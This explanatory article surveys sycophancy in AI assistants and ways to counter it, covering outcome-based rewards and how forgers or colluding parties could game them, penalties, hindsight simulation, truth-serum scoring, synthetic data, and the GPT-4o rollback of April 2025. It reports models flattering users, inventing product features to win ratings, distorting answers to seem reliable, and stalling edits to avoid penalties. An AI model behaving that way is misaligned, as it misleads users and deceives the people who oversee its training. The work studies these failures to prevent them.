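The credit a model gets also depends on whether its wins are divided by conversations or by claims filed. Suppose 100 tenants each have one conversation with a model about filing a claim. Fifty have strong cases, which win 80% of the time, and fifty have weak cases, which win 20% of the time. A model that encourages everyone to file gets 50 wins from 100 claims, while one that encourages only the tenants with strong cases gets 40 wins from 50 claims. The first model has the higher win rate per conversation (50% to 40%),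 but the second has the higher rate per claim (80% to 50%).

Which model serves tenants better depends on how much harm a lost claim does. If a loss does half as much harm as a win does good, the first model scores 50 − 25 = 25 and the second scores 40 − 5 = 35. If a loss does only a tenth as much harm, the first model leads 45 to 39. The developer therefore has to record failures as well as successes.

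### Why rare events are cheap to forge

Attested events are much rarer than clicks, so comparing two versions takes far more conversations. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Telling thumbs-up rates of 60% and 45% apart takes about 170 rated conversations per version. Telling event rates of 0.08% and 0.12% apart takes about 98,000.

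In those 98,000 conversations, the worse version produces about 78 events and the better one about 118. An attacker could close the gap by forging about 39 events, which would cost $390 if each costs $10. Forging about a dozen, for $120, would be enough to make the comparison inconclusive.

Forging clicks would cost more at this scale. Closing a gap of 15 percentage points over 98,000 rated conversations takes 14,700 forged clicks, which cost $3,675 at the invented price used earlier for verified accounts, $5 for 20 actions. Each forged event costs 40 times as much as a forged click, but the whole attack costs about a tenth as much in total because so few events decide the result.

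A developer can do this calculation in reverse to choose which kind of event to count. If someone stands to gain $50,000 from a false result, each of the 39 forgeries would have to cost about $1,300 to make the attack unprofitable.

The relevant cost is the attacker's net loss. A shop that buys its own $100 product gets the money back, minus a payment fee of perhaps $3. It could forge 39 sales for $117, even though $3,900 appeared to change hands. Mayzlin and colleagues regard the risk of exposure as the main cost of a fake hotel review. In their model, at given prices, doubling the damage from exposure halves the amount of faking but never eliminates it.

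The design's best defence against forgery is that the events are rare enough for a developer to afford to inspect them. The comparison above would involve about 235 events, including the forgeries. If an auditor checks a random 10% of them and always recognises a false one, the chance that all 39 forgeries go undetected is less than 2%. Checking every event at $20 each would cost $4,700. No developer could investigate 100,000 thumbs-up clicks like this. Some forgeries will fool an auditor, but inspection puts the burden on the developer and the forger instead of charging every honest user a fee.

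### Collusion between users and confirming parties

Events are easiest to forge when the party that confirms them also takes part in them. A repair firm could certify work it never did, and two friends could stage a dispute between landlord and tenant. Capping the number of events each party can confirm limits the damage. With a cap of three, 39 forgeries would require at least 13 dishonest parties.

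The cap works only if new parties are hard to create. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur analysed systems in which one attacker can pose as many participants. If a system accepts any newcomer that q existing members vouch for, then q dishonest members can add as many fake ones as they like. With q = 5, five dishonest repair firms could vouch for a thousand firms that don't exist, each with its own cap.

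Douceur also considered asking newcomers to prove they have their own resources, for instance by solving a computing puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the minimum computing power can still pass as 50 participants. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass as any number of participants. Douceur concluded that a large system can't reliably tell identities apart without a trusted authority. A developer should therefore accept confirmations only from parties on an independent register, such as licensed adjudicators or accredited laboratories.

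A uniform cap of three would also discard nearly all the good evidence from a national tribunal, which may confirm thousands of real outcomes a year. It makes more sense to set low caps for small or new parties and audit a sample of the confirmations from large public bodies.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a cap on money at risk that doesn't depend on counting identities. Each participant in a market for AI agents sets a monetary limit on its trust in certain others. A payment goes ahead only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through intermediaries. Good or neutral feedback frees that trust for later payments, and bad feedback uses it up. If honest participants have extended a total of $20 of trust to a group of fake identities, they can't have more than $20 at risk with that group, however much its members claim to trust one another.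 The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

A developer could borrow the idea by capping the total credit from a cluster of confirming parties based on how much independent parties trust the cluster. But AgentValve limits losses without establishing whether the work was good. It assumes that an initial set of participants is honest, and the buyer's own feedback determines whether trust is freed, so a buyer who has been flattered is counted as satisfied.

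Another risk is that a buyer in AgentValve can give dishonest bad feedback to use up other people's trust. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most H − 1 times what the attackers have paid to honest sellers, where H is the maximum number of links between buyer and seller. If H is 4, attackers who have paid $100 could destroy up to $300 of trust. A reward that subtracts for attested failures needs a similar limit, because a competitor could invent failures as easily as successes.

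### Users and tasks without events

Rulings, purchases and medical tests come disproportionately from people with the money and time to obtain them. Suppose filing a claim costs $50 and only a fifth of users can afford it. In Spence's terms, the cost has to separate true reports from false ones, but this fee would separate users by wealth. The model would learn from the results of that fifth and might recommend filing to people who would be better off with free mediation.

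The developer could pay the fee for a random sample of users. It could also give more weight to events from groups that rarely produce them. If poorer users are a tenth as likely as others to reach a ruling, counting each of their rulings ten times would make up for the difference. But a forged ruling from that group would also count ten times, so forgers would have a reason to pose as poorer users.

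Privacy is a problem because someone has to connect the conversation with its outcome, which could mean linking what a patient told a chatbot to a test result. Comparing two versions of a model needs much less information. The user could give the laboratory a random code that identifies only the version, and the laboratory would return the code with a yes or no. But training on individual replies needs a link to the text. The developer should ask for consent, although the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

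A public blockchain is a poor place for such records. De Rossi and colleagues see the permanence of the registry's entries as a security advantage because it preserves the audit trail, but a patient might see it as a reason never to take part.

Many conversations, such as those about a family quarrel or a poem, never produce a costly event confirmed from outside, so the design gives every reply in them a reward of zero. Under the reweighting formula, equal rewards leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so training on these conversations neither encourages flattery nor removes existing flattery. What the model learns on other subjects could still affect its replies in them.

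Training may also favour help that produces events that count toward the reward. If a ruling earns credit and a friendly settlement doesn't, a model could learn to send tenants to an adjudicator when a polite letter would have been enough. Counting settlements that the landlord confirms would reduce this bias, but a landlord's confirmation is easier to forge than a ruling.

### When people check surprising answers more often

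A costly event confirmed from outside is a check on the model's answer, but people don't check all answers equally. They may see no reason to ask anyone else about an answer that matches what they already believed. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, prove that this selective checking can produce sycophancy even if nobody rewards agreement.

In their mathematical model, a user has a belief about some quantity and the AI has its own evidence. An honest answer is a weighted average of the two. A more reliable AI gives more weight to its evidence, so its answers tend to be further from what the user expected. The company advertises a certain reliability, but the AI may fall short of it in the user's field. The company decides in advance how an AI that falls short should report, to make it look as reliable as advertised. The user knows this reporting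 policy but not whether the AI falls short.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company does best by exaggerating. In the paper's main numerical example, the advertised AI gives 97% of the weight to its evidence and the actual one gives 30%. The actual AI's honest answers are therefore too cautious to pass for the advertised AI's. Without any checks, the actual AI would move each answer 1.8 times as far from the user's belief as its evidence supports. This factor falls to 1.19 if the user checks a quarter of the answers, and is still 1.06 if the user checks all of them.

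The result changes if the user checks surprising answers more often. Checks are risky for the less reliable AI because even its honest answers tend to be further from the truth than the advertised AI's would be, so it gains by staying close to the user's belief, where checks are rare. In the same example, Cheng and Reshidi let the probability of a check rise from zero for answers that match the user's belief to a quarter for surprising ones. The AI's best policy was then to be sycophantic for about 85% of its assessments and to exaggerate the rest.

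They also prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty optimal for this company. A small distortion of the honest answer makes the AI look more like the advertised one, while the extra error that a check could reveal grows only with the square of the distortion. For at least some answers, the company therefore gains more than it loses by distorting the answer. The result is theoretical, with no data on real companies or users, and it depends on the company wanting to look more reliable than it is.

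A reward based on events confirmed from outside can create a similar incentive in training. Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $20,000, while the model's honest estimate is $40,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The developer learns the final cost in 1% of cases when the model repeats the user's figure, and this probability rises by 10 percentage points for every $10,000 between the model's stated estimate and the user's figure. The table compares two rewards. One subtracts the squared error, with the error measured in units of $10,000, whenever the developer learns the cost. The other gives credit only if the developer learns the cost and the stated estimate was within $10,000 of it.

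| Estimate | Chance of a check | Average penalty | Chance of credit | Average penalty, 10% random checks | Chance of credit, 10% random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (user's belief) | 1% | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| $40,000 (honest) | 21% | 0.21 | 14.3% | 0.10 | 6.8% |
| $45,000 (exaggerated) | 26% | 0.33 | 16.2% | 0.13 | 6.2% |

When surprising answers get more checks, penalising confirmed errors favours repeating the user's estimate. That estimate is usually wrong, but the developer rarely finds out. Cursor's coding model avoided penalties similarly, by asking questions to delay risky edits. Crediting only confirmed successes favours exaggeration, because bolder estimates get more checks. If the developer instead follows up a random 10% of conversations, regardless of the model's answer, the honest estimate does best under both rewards.

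This doesn't contradict Cheng and Reshidi's theorem, because these rewards depend on how close the estimate is to the truth, while the company in their theorem cares about how reliable the AI looks. A developer that trains with random checks but releases whichever version users find most impressive would bring back the theorem's incentive.

Random follow-up works well for a renovation, because the final bill arrives whatever the model predicted. It is harder for the deposit dispute. If a tenant wrongly believes they have no case and the model agrees, they will never file a claim, so there will be no ruling to count. The developer could pay an independent adjudicator to assess a random sample of these abandoned cases, with the tenants' consent.

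## Correcting the reward when approval stays in it

A developer who can't wait for attested events can keep training on approval and try to correct its bias. Researchers have tried subtracting a penalty for agreement, showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate, scoring a model's answers against its own predictions, and adding training examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant. Any of these can overcorrect, so the developer also has to check how each one affects the model's agreement with users who are right.

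### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The amount is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the averages of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing replies and corrections. Without the penalty, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀. The penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ), which is exactly the inverse, so agreement stays where it started. If corrections already do better, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

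Suppose every correction scores s and every agreeing reply scores c points more. Then m₁ = e^(β(s + c)) and m₀ = e^(βs), so m₁ / m₀ = e^(βc). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives λ = c, so the penalty equals the lead, however hard the developer optimises. In the muscle example with β = 1, agreeing replies lead by 0.5 points, so a penalty of 0.5 keeps agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to 41%. If the developer recalculates the penalty in each round, agreement is still 30% after four rounds, compared with 76% without a penalty.

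When scores vary, a penalty based on the average reward gap can be wrong. In the earlier example where one agreeing reply in a hundred gets an extreme score, corrections lead by 0.95 points on average, so a penalty seems unnecessary. None is needed at β = 0.5, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.97 at β = 1.5 and 1.70 at β = 2. A team that decides to optimise harder has to recalculate the penalty.

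The correction is minimal in that, of all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does, the penalised one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training without a penalty would produce. A developer could also get such a policy by ignoring the reward on these prompts, but the penalty makes all agreeing replies less likely by the same factor, so training can still favour a clear correction over a curt one. The penalty does not remove flattery that the base model already had. Lowering agreement in the muscle example from 30% to 10% would require raising λ from 0.5 to 1.85.

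So far, this result applies only to ideal training. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, and they leave open whether a minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. They therefore suggest a single λ that keeps agreement constant on average, but agreement can still change on individual questions. Suppose that before training, a model agrees 30% of the time on each of two equally common questions, β is 1, and agreeing earns one point more reward than not agreeing on the first question and the same reward on the second. A shared penalty of 0.55 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 40% on the first question and falls to 20% on the second.

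The penalty also depends on judging whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it. An automated detector can make the second judgment, but a reply may support a belief only through what it emphasises or leaves out, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Training then reinforces the endorsements the detector misses. Suppose that 30% of replies agree with the user, the detector catches 90% of those, agreeing replies score one point higher before the penalty, and the penalty is one point. Agreement then rises to only 33% at β = 1 but to 87% at β = 5, where the detector flags just 5% of replies.

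Mistakes in the first judgment suppress warranted agreement. The formula applies no penalty when the user is right, but the developer needs some kind of fact-checker to know that. Suppose the fact-checker wrongly marks a true belief as false, and the developer uses the larger penalty of 1.85 at β = 1. If the reward is otherwise neutral, a model that would have agreed 90% of the time agrees only 59% of the time.

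An earlier experiment tested a related penalty. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to tell sycophantic replies from others. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward, chosen so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward between replies to the same prompt.

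In the test, a chat model commented on each of 300 poems after the user said they liked it, after the user said they disliked it, and without any opinion from the user. GPT-4 judged how often each stated opinion made the comment more positive than the one written without an opinion. The difference between these two rates measured sycophancy. As the number of candidate comments increased to 32, the difference grew when the original reward picked the best one and shrank when the reward with the penalty did.

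Shapira and colleagues cite this as evidence for their shared penalty. It supports subtracting a sycophancy score, but it provides little evidence about the minimal version, because Papadatos and Freedman didn't limit the penalty to false beliefs or calculate its size from m₁ and m₀. Best-of-32 also puts less pressure on the probe than a long reinforcement-learning run could, and the researchers warn that probes can be brittle. Their measure can't show whether the model still gave deserved praise, because a model that was equally harsh about every poem would get a perfect result.

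### Letting raters see a simulated outcome

An agreement penalty requires someone to know that the user is wrong. Hindsight simulation avoids this by collecting ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the assistant's words influence that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a good rating by making the user too optimistic. In the paper's method, the user makes a decision, a second model simulates what happens next, and the user or another evaluator gives a rating after seeing the simulation.

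The researchers tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, a simulated customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chose one of three options or none. Only the assistant could see the options' features. True benefit was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option failed the requirement. For a suitable option, it was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes, and the assistants were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

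In the shopping task, a Llama-2 assistant trained with reinforcement learning on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true benefit was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the assistant was instead trained on hindsight ratings, which customers gave after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, its rating was 0.41 and its true benefit was 0.18. In the other two tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered the benefit, while training on hindsight ratings raised the benefit.

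Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop, 100 with each of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant after making their choice and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
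| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a thumbs-up at the end of the chat would not have distinguished the two assistants. But the purchases were imaginary, and the participants chose from a few fixed questions and got replies the models had written in advance. Someone who really wants a particular television might react differently.

The simulator will sometimes be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors give the assistant no reason to deceive as long as they don't depend on what the assistant said. They also tested a weaker simulator, replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. The benefit after training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator, and still far better than −0.71.

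But a model can still learn to give bad advice from errors of this kind. Suppose a user wants to open a café that has a 20% chance of success, and the simulator estimates 60%. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, encouraging the user is worth −0.6 on average, but the simulated outcomes average +0.2. Training would then favour encouragement, even though no reply had misled the simulator. The simulator was unlikely to make this mistake in the shopping task because it only had to look up a product's features.

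Keeping the simulator independent of the assistant would also be harder in ordinary conversations. The simulator needs information about the café to predict how it will do, and most of the available information is in the chat. If it reads the assistant's replies, a persuasive one might sway it just as it sways the user. Giving it only the user's messages would prevent that but would still expose it to the user's optimism.

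Hindsight helps only with what the rater gets to see. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the assistant mentioned only the $950 one. The buyer learned that its racks were adjustable but not that the other model was $180 cheaper. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. An assistant trained this way could therefore wrongly talk someone out of a purchase without getting a lower rating, much as Williams and colleagues' booking model learned to discourage travellers.

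In principle, the method should not suppress warranted agreement, because its reward depends on the outcome and not on whether the reply agreed. Nobody has tested this directly. Its effect on sycophancy outside shopping was small. On a benchmark of how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, the original Llama-3 model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. The extra computing takes little time compared with waiting months for real outcomes. Generating the training comparisons took more than two days, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed four graphics processors.

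### Scoring answers against predictions

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys, needs neither raters nor correct answers. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as the reward for a language model, with 64 of its replies to the same prompt as the respondents. For each reply,

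score = log(actual share of its answer / predicted share) − error of its own prediction.

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions, and the error is the KL divergence between the actual shares and the reply's prediction.

Suppose a user believes that muscle can turn into fat, and the model has to answer true or false. Of ten replies, four agree with the user by answering "true" and six answer "false". If all ten make the same prediction, they have the same error term, so their scores can differ only in the first part.

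| Predicted share of "true" | Actual share | First part for "true" | First part for "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | −0.41 | +0.41 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | +0.69 | −0.29 |

In the first row, "false" is more common than predicted, so training reinforces the correction. In the last row, more replies sided with the user than predicted, so training reinforces agreement. The error term is supposed to prevent this by rewarding accurate predictions. In four of the five runs that used some form of the score, sycophancy rose briefly early in training, as the theory would lead us to expect while the predictions are still poor. But each version was run only once, so the rise could also be chance.

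The score can favour honest answers even if the predictions are good, because predictions differ between replies. When one reply reaches "false" by its own reasoning, that is some evidence that others will too, so its prediction for "false" should be higher than the prediction in a reply that reached "true". The replies that reached "true" pull the group's prediction for "false" down. Based on the evidence from a reply that honestly reached "false", that answer should therefore be more common than the group predicted. A reply that just copies the user's opinion makes no use of this evidence.

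Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in very large groups, a reply that copies the user earns less reward on average than an honest one. They don't prove that training makes a model less sycophantic. The proof treats replies as independent draws from a single underlying belief, so each reply is evidence about the others. It also assumes that sycophancy affects only the final answer, so that with a fixed probability a reply gives the user's view whatever its reasoning concluded. The proof doesn't apply if the user's opinion changes how the model reasons. The prompt also asked the model to predict how many people would answer "true", but the score compared this prediction with the model's own replies.

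On SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the method reduced the share of test questions on which a user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. The model's accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. But on the same test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size hardly changed, and Phi-3 gave a sensible result only at a checkpoint that the researchers picked by hand. In a second test, all five models held out longer, on average, against repeated pressure, though the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

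Leaving out the prediction error made the model give the same answer to every question. Under the training prompt, measured sycophancy fell sharply because the user's opinion no longer affected the answer. Only the drop in accuracy, to about 50%, revealed the problem. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much as using the full score, which the theory can't explain. The researchers suggest that part of the effect may come from the prompt, which told the model it would get a higher reward for answers that were more common than expected.

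The score has no effect when the replies are unanimous. If all 64 agree with the user and confidently predict that agreement, each scores zero and training changes nothing. The score also requires answers that a program can count, so it can't be applied directly to a poem or a family quarrel.

The method doesn't penalise a model for agreeing when it already believes the user is right. In one of the researchers' examples, the model's replies would favour the user's view 90% of the time even without any sycophancy. Always agreeing then earns a reward of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honest reporting. The method is risky when the user knows better than the model, because the reward favours what the model already believes. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that it would preserve mistaken beliefs. Their measure of sycophancy has the same weakness, because it counts a change from a wrong answer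 to a right one as a failure.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

A developer that has correct answers can train the model on them. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to answer according to the facts.

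The researchers first removed any claim that the model got wrong without hearing an opinion. If the model doesn't know whether a claim is true, the correct answers look random to it, and it may learn to agree or disagree at random. This step mattered a great deal. One model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically without it and almost perfectly with it. (*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies the same restriction to measurement, so that ignorance doesn't count as sycophancy.)

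After training, the larger models rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 even if the user endorsed them, whereas before they had usually agreed. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and always agreed with the false sums. On questions without a correct answer, the models repeated the user's opinion 5–10% less often. According to Papadatos and Freedman, however, this benefit appeared in only one of the three sets of opinion questions, not in those on politics or philosophy. The training took little compute, with 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which had 540 billion parameters.

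The Flan-PaLM models are long out of date, but training on synthetic data still compares well with other methods. When Mytsyk and colleagues applied it to SmolLM3, the user's opinion changed 1% of answers, compared with 4% for their own method and 5% for reinforcement learning on correct answers. With 100 test questions, these differences amount to a few answers, but synthetic data needed about an eightieth of the computing that the Truth Serum did. Tuning 32 of the model's attention heads needed as little computing and brought the figure to 3%, but the tuned model lost 12–15 points of accuracy when the researchers changed the format of the prompt. Developers should test any repair on prompts that look different from those used in training.

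Because synthetic examples include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, they teach a model that a user's opinion contains no information, rather than teaching it to disagree. But a user's opinion often does contain information. The invented users in Wei and colleagues' data were professors with doctorates in linguistics, commenting on claims that the prompt described as being about linguistics, yet their opinions were random. A model that generalised too broadly from such examples might ignore an electrician who says that a circuit is live. Wei and colleagues tried to test whether the trained models still agreed with correct sums, but the models couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even when the user gave no opinion.

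### Using a sycophancy score as a reward

OpenAI used a more general version of the penalty to train GPT-5. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the main model were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

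This is the only one of these repairs with published results from a product in daily use, and the reductions are large. But the system card doesn't explain what the score counts, how much weight it had, or whether the same grader was used in both training and testing. If the same grader was used, some of the improvement could come from flattery it misses, like the endorsements the detector missed in the example above. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

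A single score also tells a developer little about what has changed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, and that politeness can look like sycophancy without doing any harm. A model rewarded on such a score could improve it mainly by dropping compliments while still accepting false claims. Separate scores for false agreement, excessive praise and validation of bad decisions would show this. OpenAI's section on sycophancy reports no test of whether the model agrees when it should.

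### Agreement with users who are right

The missing tests matter because sycophancy and warranted agreement tend to rise and fall together. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted an answer when the user suggested it and when a source described as reliable did. The suggested answer was correct on half of the questions. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A model can therefore score low on sycophancy because it resists suggestions in general, though comparisons between models don't show what a particular repair would do.

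*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested ways to reduce sycophancy, both during training and while the model was running. It measured how often a model gave in to unsupported pressure and how often it changed its answer in response to real evidence. Making a model less likely to give in often made it less responsive to evidence too, even when the training targeted both behaviours. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, and attempts to adjust them separately brought only modest gains that varied by model.

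Reducing sycophancy can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and users challenge every answer. If it abandons 10% of its correct answers and fixes half of its wrong ones, it ends up with 82 correct. A repair that halves both rates makes the model look half as sycophantic but leaves it with only 81 correct. Developers should therefore weigh an agreement penalty or a sycophancy score against a measure of how often the model accepts valid corrections.

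*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when the model had no room to finish its reasoning. With enough room, the two were distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect. Developers should therefore let the model finish reasoning before deciding how strong a penalty to apply, since a penalty based on truncated replies might do unnecessary damage.

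These repairs don't change what the company wants from the model, so the incentive to flatter that Cheng and Reshidi derived from selective checking would remain. That incentive weakens as the AI's actual reliability approaches the advertised level, so a company could also reduce it by advertising a lower level.

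## Checking a model before and after release

Training can produce a sycophantic model even with a corrected reward, so the developer also has to test the model itself. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case in which such tests failed. The company ran several kinds of checks on the update, and none stopped its release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

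OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

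The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

| Check | Result before release | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
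| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | It had no sufficiently detailed measure of sycophancy |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed | Research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process |

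The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI knows what the update contained and how the checks turned out, but its explanation of the cause is tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes the reward weights, a measured rate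 of sycophancy, or a version retrained without one of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

It is plausible that changes that looked harmless individually did damage together. Suppose that the primary reward favors corrections over agreement by 0.5 points, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 0.2 points towards agreement. With any one change, corrections still lead by 0.3 points, so training still reduces agreement. With all three, agreement leads by 0.1. A team that tests the changes separately would approve them all. It should also test the combined model and, if that fails, retrain it with each change left out in turn. In this example, leaving out any one change would put corrections ahead again, so the failure would have no single cause.

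### Why the A/B test looked good

The result of an A/B test depends on what the developer chooses to count. A fault that users like raises their approval just as a real improvement would, and a larger test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose a new version differs from the old one only in flattering people more, and this raises the share of ratings that are thumbs-up from 80% to 82%. The test would probably be inconclusive with 1,000 ratings per version, but with 10,000 it would probably show a statistically significant improvement.

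The April test was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. This kind of test can still find faults that users dislike, such as slow replies. It can also detect sycophancy if the developer grades a sample of each version's replies for it, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.

### Goblins that outlived their reward

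A model can keep a habit after the reward that reinforced it is withdrawn. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced them to Nerdy, a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward for sounding nerdy was partly responsible. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, this reward scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem.

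OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion during training when the instructions were absent. For rare words, an equal proportional rise means an equal shift in log-odds, so the habit grew about as fast outside the rewarded conversations as inside them. This is a measured example of a habit spreading from some prompts to others, which the reweighting formula leaves out.

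The habit also reached GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality option. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in its coding tool, Codex.

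OpenAI directly measured how much the reward favored creature words and saw the habit spread during training. It attributes the later model's habit to developers reusing a model's own outputs as training examples. That explanation is likely but less certain, because the company doesn't report training a version without those examples. The reward was based on OpenAI's idea of a personality, not on users' clicks, but a habit learned from clicks could persist in the same way.

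Mentions of goblins are also easy to find with a word search, whereas someone has to judge whether praise or agreement was deserved. Even careful filtering may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, cite two recent studies in which models became sycophantic after training on filtered data, which consisted of preferences in one study and example replies in the other.

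### A test for each form of sycophancy

A release needs at least one test for each form of sycophancy, and every test needs a counterpart that catches overcorrection.

| Form | Test | Failure | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | Ask about the claim with and without the user's opinion | The opinion makes a false answer more likely | Users who are right |
| Dropping a right answer | Challenge answers that the model got right | A right answer becomes wrong | Valid corrections of wrong answers |
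| Excessive praise | Submit work of known quality | More praise than the work deserves | Excellent work |
| Validating a bad decision | Have a user press for support over several turns | The model endorses the decision | Whether the model still acknowledges the user's feelings |

Blank, Ying and colleagues provide a useful design for the second test in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They took 1,000 exam questions that all their models answered correctly at first, challenged each answer once, and counted changes from right to wrong. Every model faces the same questions, so a difference in scores can't come from challenging one model on harder questions. But questions that every model gets right are probably easy, and models give in less often when they are sure of the answer. The researchers also told the models to reply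 with only a concise answer. A developer should add harder questions and repeat the test with the product's actual instructions.

The wording of the challenge matters as well. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the SycEval benchmark, points out that SycEval varies both the timing and the strength of the user's objection, so either could explain a difference in scores. It also cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user phrases the same point as a question instead of an assertion. A team should vary timing, strength and phrasing one at a time.

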